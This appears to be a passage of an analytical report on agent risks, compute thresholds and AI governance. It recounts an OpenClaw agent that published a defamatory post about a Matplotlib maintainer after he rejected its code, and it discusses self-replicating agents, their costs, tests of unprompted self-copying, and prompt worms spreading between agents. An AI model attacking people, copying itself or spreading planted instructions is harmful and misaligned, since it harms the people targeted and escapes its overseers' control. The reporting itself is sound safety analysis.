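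Steinberger thinks critics exaggerate. He points out that many engineers already run programming agents with the permission checks turned off, and that the risk is much smaller if only the owner can message the agent and it stays on a private network. Those restrictions help keep strangers out, but they would not have saved Yue's email, and an agent that reads email or web pages still takes in text that strangers wrote.

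### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts. Willison describes it as a minor performance improvement, for a task labelled as suitable for beginners. In the agent's test, the new code cut the time for one operation by 36 percent, from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second.

Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected it. The project required human involvement in new code, and he had written up the task for a newcomer to learn from. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too unreliable to use anyway.

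The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy. It then linked to the post under the rejected change, where other developers would see it. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), called this a counterattack. It complained that the project had accepted a 25 percent improvement from Shambaugh himself, and its list of lessons included fighting back and using research on a person as a weapon. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

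In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually when people had read its post but not his account. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and apologised.

Shambaugh lost many hours to the affair, but his reputation seems to have survived. He was unusually well prepared. He knew what OpenClaw was, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and published a detailed reply within a day. Someone who discovered such a post months later, after an employer had read it, would have had a much harder time.

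### What the owner had told the agent

The owner came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports. The owner said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. The owner's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the owner usually told it to reply without asking. After people objected to the attack, the owner told it to act more professionally and left it running for six days.

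OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file. The version the owner released described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an "asshole". It contained nothing about attacking anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file itself, and the owner did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

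The owner has not proved any of this and has an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI.

Shambaugh's best evidence is the activity record. The account worked day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in, so it is unlikely that a person was typing everything. The record is much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because it would look the same if the owner had sent a single short message. On that point, he relies more on the apology, the lack of further attacks and the owner's word.

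Shambaugh argues that whether the owner ordered the attack makes little difference to victims, since easy, untraceable harassment is harmful either way. It does matter for prevention. If the owner ordered the attack, this was an ordinary case of misuse with a new tool. If the owner's account is true, the harm required no malice and very little skill, and the owner could have prevented it by reading the post before it was published.

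### What an agent needs to keep running

Rathbun stayed online because its owner did not turn it off. Other people had trouble stopping it because they didn't know who owned it. The owner also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

But the agent still needed those companies, because without a model it would have been only a folder of text files. *The Complexity of Community* (Rathbun, 2026) describes an automated proposal to delete the attack posts so that the agent would comply with the terms of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. The agent's GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down, and there is no sign that the agent resisted.

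An agent that continued against its owner's wishes would have to replace everything the owner provides. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a theoretical paper, sets out what this would take. The agent would have to earn its own money, rent computers, and move its memory and passwords to new copies of itself without human help. To last, it would also have to repair and adapt its own software as conditions changed. The copies would survive as a group only if:

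rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

Suppose 100 copies of an agent together start five new copies a day, while people shut down eight. The total falls by three a day and reaches zero after about 33 days. If the copies instead started eight a day and people shut down five, the total would double in about 33 days.

The condition is too simple, because several copies can be taken down at once. If all the copies use one company's model through the same account, the company can stop them by closing that account.

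An agent could avoid that by running on an open-weight model, but this makes each copy much more expensive. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which tests whether agents copy themselves, explains the difference. An agent on a closed model only has to copy its program and settings. One on an open model has to copy the weights as well, and then start the model on suitable hardware. The testers gave each open model four data-centre chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost:

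4 × $2 × 24 = $192 a day

Running Kimi K3 at the earlier estimate of $72 an hour would cost $1,728 a day, and every copy would have to earn or steal that much. A small model on a gaming card would be far cheaper but worse at making money and avoiding detection.

The models that Bengio and colleagues reviewed could not reliably rent a server to copy themselves to. Later tests check whether agents copy themselves without being told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) both have an agent manage a computer service. In some runs, an automatic process keeps removing copies of the service, and the testers watch whether the agent makes more.

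Such behaviour is hard to interpret, because a human administrator whose job was to keep a service running might also start another copy, with no thought of self-preservation. The testers also provide the computers and the permission to use them. The agent does not have to earn money, prove its identity or hide from anyone looking for it, so passing the test would not show that it could keep running for a month on the open internet.

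### One agent and thousands

A failure that is rare for one agent can become routine when many people run the same program. If one agent in 10,000 published an attack on a stranger each year, few owners would worry about the risk, but 200,000 agents would produce about 20 victims a year. Nobody knows the real rate or how many copies of OpenClaw are running, since people can star it on GitHub without installing it.

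Accidents like these are separate, so shutting down one agent doesn't stop the others. A flaw in the shared software, such as ClawJacked, exposes all the agents at once. But a single fix could also reach every owner, which would be impossible if each had written a different program.

Agents can also affect each other. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, filled with manifestos and discussions of consciousness, and people begged Steinberger to shut it down. He calls it "the finest slop" and suspects that some people told their agents to write something frightening. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study that attributed about 54 percent of the activity to humans posing as bots. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents were plotting anything.

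A more serious worry is that agents may follow instructions they find in each other's messages. Xakep reports early signs of "prompt worms", pieces of text that get an agent to pass them on to other agents. A prompt worm could spread without any of the abilities that a self-copying model needs, such as renting computers or earning money, because the owners of the affected agents would already be paying to run them.

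How far a worm could spread would depend on how easily the agents' models were tricked. Steinberger says that the newest models are much better at recognising hidden instructions, though the problem remains unsolved. He warns users against cheap or local models because they are easily tricked. A company that sells access to a model can also block a known worm for all its customers at once. Someone who runs a small model at home avoids the company's control, but strangers can take over their agent more easily.

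## Could a new algorithm put human-level AI on one machine?

BOSSAI and OpenClaw get nearly all of their ability from models that others trained at great expense. A far more efficient way of training AI could end that dependence. Some researchers believe that such a method exists and that it would make it possible to train a human-level AI on one gaming computer. Nobody has done this, so the evidence comes from comparisons with the brain and with past discoveries.

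### The vulnerable world

Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world* describes futures in which a very large number of people can build unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone can build a safe version. AGI is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a human can. Bergal considers these futures most likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI and progress depends more on better software than on more computing power. They could also come about if individuals' computers improve quickly and unsafe AGI needs fewer new ideas than safe AGI. They would also be more likely if organisations couldn't keep their software secret for long.

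Bergal extrapolated from a field in which large organisations made most of the advances and smaller teams soon reproduced them with far fewer resources. GPT-2 fits that pattern well, but more recent models fit it less well because small teams now mostly build on models that companies have given away.

The phrase "vulnerable world" comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion, using only glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. With the easy method, a few people would have destroyed cities even if nearly everyone else had behaved well.

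Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

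Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His main example of a technology that could empower individuals in this way is biology. Bergal applies the idea to AI.

The number of people who have the technology makes an enormous difference. Suppose 20,000 people could build a catastrophic AI, and each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them did would be:

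1 − (1 − 1/20,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

If only five companies could build it, with the same odds for each, the chance would be 0.025 percent.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he also warns against relying too much on governance to prevent it.

### The argument for a brain-like algorithm

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes in detail how so many people could end up with AGI. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden jump from unimpressive to superhuman AI.) Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never become superintelligent. He expects a different kind to replace them, probably within 5 to 25 years.

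Byrnes's evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units of similar design, and Byrnes believes it starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything. The same design has let people invent farming, science and computers, none of which they evolved to do. The instructions for growing a brain also have to fit in the genome, so they can't be extremely complicated. Byrnes guesses that once someone understands the algorithm, a single gaming card will be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could then build a superintelligence.

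John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game Doom, has a similar view of the software. The profile *John Carmack* quotes him as saying, "The programming for AGI is going to be something that one person could write." He expects the program to take tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions. He started Keen Technologies in 2022 to look for it.

To get from these views to a catastrophe that one person causes, four things have to be true:

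1. A human-level AI needs little computing power to run.
2. An undiscovered algorithm would also make it cheap to train.
3. One person could find that algorithm without large experiments.
4. That person would get there before the large laboratories, or could do great harm even if the laboratories were first.

Byrnes argues for the first two at length. His argument does not depend on the third, because he expects researchers to publish the algorithm, so a lone builder would only have to copy it.

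### How much computing the brain does

In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes starts from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith counts the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, and multiplies them by how often signals cross them and how much arithmetic each signal might represent:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 signals a second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per signal) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

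The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom. Byrnes favours the lower figures and settles on 10¹⁴ operations a second as a cautious upper limit. An RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, can do 8.3 × 10¹³, which is almost as much.

Byrnes expects the true requirement to be lower still, because a program can do what the brain does without imitating every neuron. He compares this to running old video games on a newer computer. The Super Nintendo's processor ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing the console perfectly took a machine a thousand times faster, but in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz computers with less exact software. Byrnes thinks a similar shortcut might reduce the brain estimate by a factor of 100, although he admits he gives no justification for that number.

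Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus disagree. The median estimate from 108 people was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, which would take about 3,600 of these cards. Byrnes suspects that many of them imagined a huge language model that could pass the site's test by brute force, whereas he is asking about an AI that could invent new science as ably as the mathematician John von Neumann did.

Memory may be a bigger problem than arithmetic. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, but raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A hundred gigabytes would fit on four 32-gigabyte gaming cards. An AI that needed a byte for every synapse would take 100 terabytes, or more than 3,000 cards. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI, thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 cards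 because of memory. Byrnes replies that people outperform language models because they can work out how to do unfamiliar things, not because they store more facts.

Byrnes gives a 75 percent probability that a single gaming PC from 2023 could run a human-level AI. That seems too high given how widely the estimates vary, but one PC is well within the plausible range. His figure also assumes that people have had about three years to make the algorithm more efficient after it becomes widely known, so the first version might need far more hardware.

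### Whether training could be as cheap

A model that takes little compute to run can still take an enormous amount to train. Byrnes thinks this gap is much smaller for brains. Raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate that training might take several hundred million times as much compute as a year of work.

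Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so at his upper limit for the brain, growing up takes:

10¹⁴ × (6.3 × 10⁸) = 6.3 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 1/300 of the estimate for GPT-4. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates, with training costs based on the rate paid for nanochat in January 2026.

| Estimate of the brain's computing | FLOP a second | RTX 4090 cards to match it | FLOP in 20 years | Cost of that much training |
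|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 1 | 6.3 × 10²¹ | $11,000 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 1 to 2 | 6.3 × 10²² | $106,000 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | $106 million |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | $320 million |

Only the lowest estimate is within an individual's means. Even at Byrnes's upper limit, training would take 24 years on a single card. He expects it to take a couple of weeks, because the algorithm would need so little compute and would be easy to split across many chips. But finishing in two weeks would take about 630 cards, which would cost around $1.6 million at $2,500 each. If the brain estimate is 100 times too high, as Byrnes suspects, six or seven cards would be enough. So his claim that an individual could train a human-level AI in weeks depends heavily on that factor of 100, which he doesn't justify.

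Another objection is that evolution has already done much of the brain's training. On this view, a newborn's brain contains complex machinery refined over millions of generations, and programmers would have to reproduce it. Byrnes accepts that some such machinery exists, but thinks a small team could work it out by trial and error.

There is also no precedent for such a large improvement in AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. Two weeks on one RTX 4090 comes to about 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/200,000 of GPT-4's training. Closing that gap would take about six advances as large as the transformer:

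ln(200,000) ÷ ln(7.2) ≈ 6.2

And the result would only match GPT-4. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, one participant expects software to become only 10 to 1,000 times more efficient before further progress requires slow changes to hardware. Another replies that the same reasoning would seem to rule out the gap between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are fairly similar.

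Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields where people could make a lot of money from them, though his exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. But he considers past trends irrelevant to a new kind of algorithm, and the brain can learn from far less data than language models use. Carmack makes a similar point. A one-year-old is already plainly intelligent after a year of sight, which at 30 frames a second is about a billion frames and, he says, would fit on a thumb drive.

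The brain is good evidence that a more efficient algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence that anyone will find one soon or that it would run well on a graphics card. One reader of *Foom and Doom 1* complained in a comment that its controversial claims rest only on Byrnes's intuition, which is a fair criticism of his numbers for training.

### Whether one person could find it

Some of the most important discoveries in AI needed so little hardware that a person with good savings could have afforded the experiments. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular, on two gaming graphics cards in less than a week. In 2017, a team of eight, most of them at Google, trained the larger of the original transformers on eight chips in three and a half days.

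But these researchers were experts who worked in teams, and we remember them because their ideas worked at much larger scales. Many other ideas looked promising in small experiments but later failed. Somebody had to pay for the large experiments that showed which ideas worked, and companies still use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Experiments therefore probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic performed than of spending, though that share may still be large.

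If Byrnes is right, an individual could avoid this expense, because a full-scale experiment would need only a few cards. The third premise therefore depends on the second. If training is expensive, a lone researcher will have trouble even recognising the right algorithm.

Carmack is right about the length of the code, but that doesn't help much, because the hard part is knowing what to write. Nanochat trains a chatbot with about 8,000 lines, so one person can already write the code for a language model. Carmack has a company and the help of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In 2025, he was testing a robot that plays a real Atari console through a camera and a mechanical joystick, and talking about the basic problems that remained unsolved (Amii, *Keen Technologies Research Directions*). Three years is not long for such a difficult problem, but his experience shows that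 even a brilliant programmer with money can't simply sit down and write an AGI.

Neuroscientists have not found the algorithm either, despite decades of work and billions of dollars. They have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes argues that this doesn't show the answer is complicated. He pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was then unproved despite a $1 million prize, but that its proof might still turn out to be simple.

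Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, and would never work as independent researchers. That prediction already looks weaker, because an agent working without supervision found the improvements behind nanochat's 9 March record. If a new algorithm exists, AI systems may well help find it.

### Who would get there first

Research agents help both individuals and laboratories, but they probably help laboratories more. An individual gains skills they could not afford to hire, but a laboratory can run thousands of agents, give them far more chips for experiments, and use models it has not released. When Prime Intellect had two agents improve a training recipe, most of the cost was computing, which an individual has little of. An individual would have a better chance if the missing idea took a lot of thought and few experiments, although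 a laboratory can also pay for more thought.

Byrnes's own figures also favour organisations. He guesses that once the new kind of AI starts doing anything impressive, making it superintelligent will take between zero and 30 person-years of work. At the high end, someone working alone would need 30 years, while a laboratory with 300 people on the project could finish in about five weeks if the work divided evenly. The individual would have a realistic chance of finishing first only near the low end.

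The first working version is also likely to waste computing power, so a company with a huge cluster could run it years before it fit on a gaming card. Another comment on *Foom and Doom 1* says developers could combine the new algorithm with the methods they already use for language models, which would make progress more gradual. In response to the first point, Byrnes says people do far more tinkering on small computers than on giant ones. A university group that found a much better algorithm might improve it on its own machines instead of looking for investors.

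Even if laboratories build AGI first, individuals could copy the method later if it leaks or appears in a journal. The usual answer is that companies and governments would by then have much stronger AI, which they could use to protect everyone. Byrnes doubts that they would use it well. As a comparison, he notes that governments have failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though they have plenty of power and intelligent advisers. He also argues that a system that can help cause a pandemic is dangerous even if somebody else has a better one.

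That is a serious argument, but it concerns a later period in which AGI already exists and the world has had at least some warning. It gives little support to the idea that an unknown person could suddenly build the first AGI at home. For that to happen, the algorithm would have to be cheap to test, the companies would have to overlook it, and its discoverer would have to keep quiet and finish the work alone.

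### A treaty to limit private chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building it. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs, track AI chips and ban some kinds of research.

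The treaty would require any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a registered facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and estimates that an H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most home computers. By that estimate, the limit equals about 48 to 160 home computers, so it would not affect the individual builders described here unless they pooled their hardware.

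The draft also limits how much compute a training run can use, wherever it takes place.

| Rule in the draft | Training compute | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training needs approval and monitoring | Above 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days |
| No further training of models that predate the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | 73 days |
| No training at all | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |

These times assume that each chip achieves half of its maximum speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. In a year, the cluster could therefore do:

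16 × 10¹⁵ × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about as much as OpenAI used for gpt-oss-20B, and one-fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Without approval, such a run would become illegal after the first week. The chip limit is meant to make cheating slow, since anyone who hid 16 chips would need two years to reach the level at which all training is banned.

Scher and colleagues had several reasons for choosing a limit of 16 H100s. Very few individuals own that many, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. Models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. The coalition would also have to find the clusters, and small ones are harder to find. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but a cluster of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Scher and colleagues concede that the limit might have to fall to eight.

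*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains MIRI's training limits in more detail. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Many open models already exceed them. The same amount of compute will produce stronger models as methods improve, which is a reason for low limits even though critics can reasonably point out that the world has survived much larger training runs.

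### What the chip limit would miss

The treaty would do little to restrict the algorithm Byrnes imagines. Using his upper limit for the brain's computing speed, sixteen H100s could do the equivalent of 20 years of brain activity in about 46 days. They could match two weeks of training on an RTX 4090 in less than two hours. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its training limits says that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, and that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low.

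Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing research in which the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a single H100 could do more in three years than 16 can now, and a home computer would match those 16 H100s in about three and a half to four and a half years. A wholly different kind of AI might need far less compute from the start, and they say the treaty would not work in that case.

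They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. The draft would control or ban work on methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI. It also lists training across many separate locations, so it would presumably cover Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1. Small-scale research into new algorithms would be much harder to police than chips, since it can look like any other programming. Byrnes, whose argument could be used to justify this treaty, considers such regulation so unlikely that he calls it a waste of time to discuss. He also thinks that monitoring large data centres would help only slightly.

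The treaty would not prevent most of the harm that individuals already do with AI. People could still download existing open models, run them at home and make small changes to them, because Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop that. The s1 group's training run took seven chip-hours, while a training run of 10²² FLOP takes about 2,800 chip-hours.

### Cost, enforcement and liberty

Scher and colleagues accept that under their plan the world would give up some of the benefits of better AI, technology companies and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. They also accept that inspections could expose trade secrets. They think a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify all this, and say that many experts put the risk at around that level. Someone who considers the risk much smaller, or expects safety research to keep up, could reasonably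 reject the plan.

Enforcement would be hardest against small-scale efforts. Governments could use sales records, interviews with technicians and tips from whistleblowers, but a determined group could buy chips one at a time and assemble them later. It could also spread training across many clusters that were each below the limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses this problem. Some countries might refuse to join, but MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could still deter them. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks or military strikes on sites where someone is trying to build superintelligence, though these could start a war.

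The threat to liberty depends on how low the limit has to be. A limit of 16 H100s would mainly burden companies, universities and researchers. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The research ban is more intrusive because it would make some ideas illegal to develop or share. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would create some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the present course is riskier.

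If one gaming card became enough for human-level AI, the authorities would have to watch private homes. Nvidia had reportedly sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly to individuals. Bostrom concludes that to be generally able to survive inventions of this kind, we would need constant worldwide surveillance, perhaps before the invention existed. He presents this as a consequence to weigh and does not recommend it. Surveillance on that scale would itself be a catastrophe if a government abused it, and the evidence that a gaming card could be enough for human-level AI is far too weak to justify it now.

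### How far existing laws reach

American lawmakers have taken almost the opposite approach. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which also used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

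Both laws place their main duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these companies must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's law also protects whistleblowers. Neither law requires a person to register their chips or ask permission to train a model.

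SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the amount at which MIRI's proposed treaty would start to require approval. Training a model with that much compute would take 16 H100s about 200 years and cost about $170 million at nanochat's rate. Laws like this make sense if the most dangerous models come from rich companies, as the most capable ones have so far.

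Someone who trained a human-level AI on a gaming card would not have to publish a safety plan or report an accident under either law. Two weeks of training on an RTX 4090 uses only a millionth of California's compute threshold, and little more than twice what nanochat used in January 2026. If lawmakers lowered the threshold enough to cover such a run, it would also cover hobbyists training chatbots only slightly better than GPT-2.
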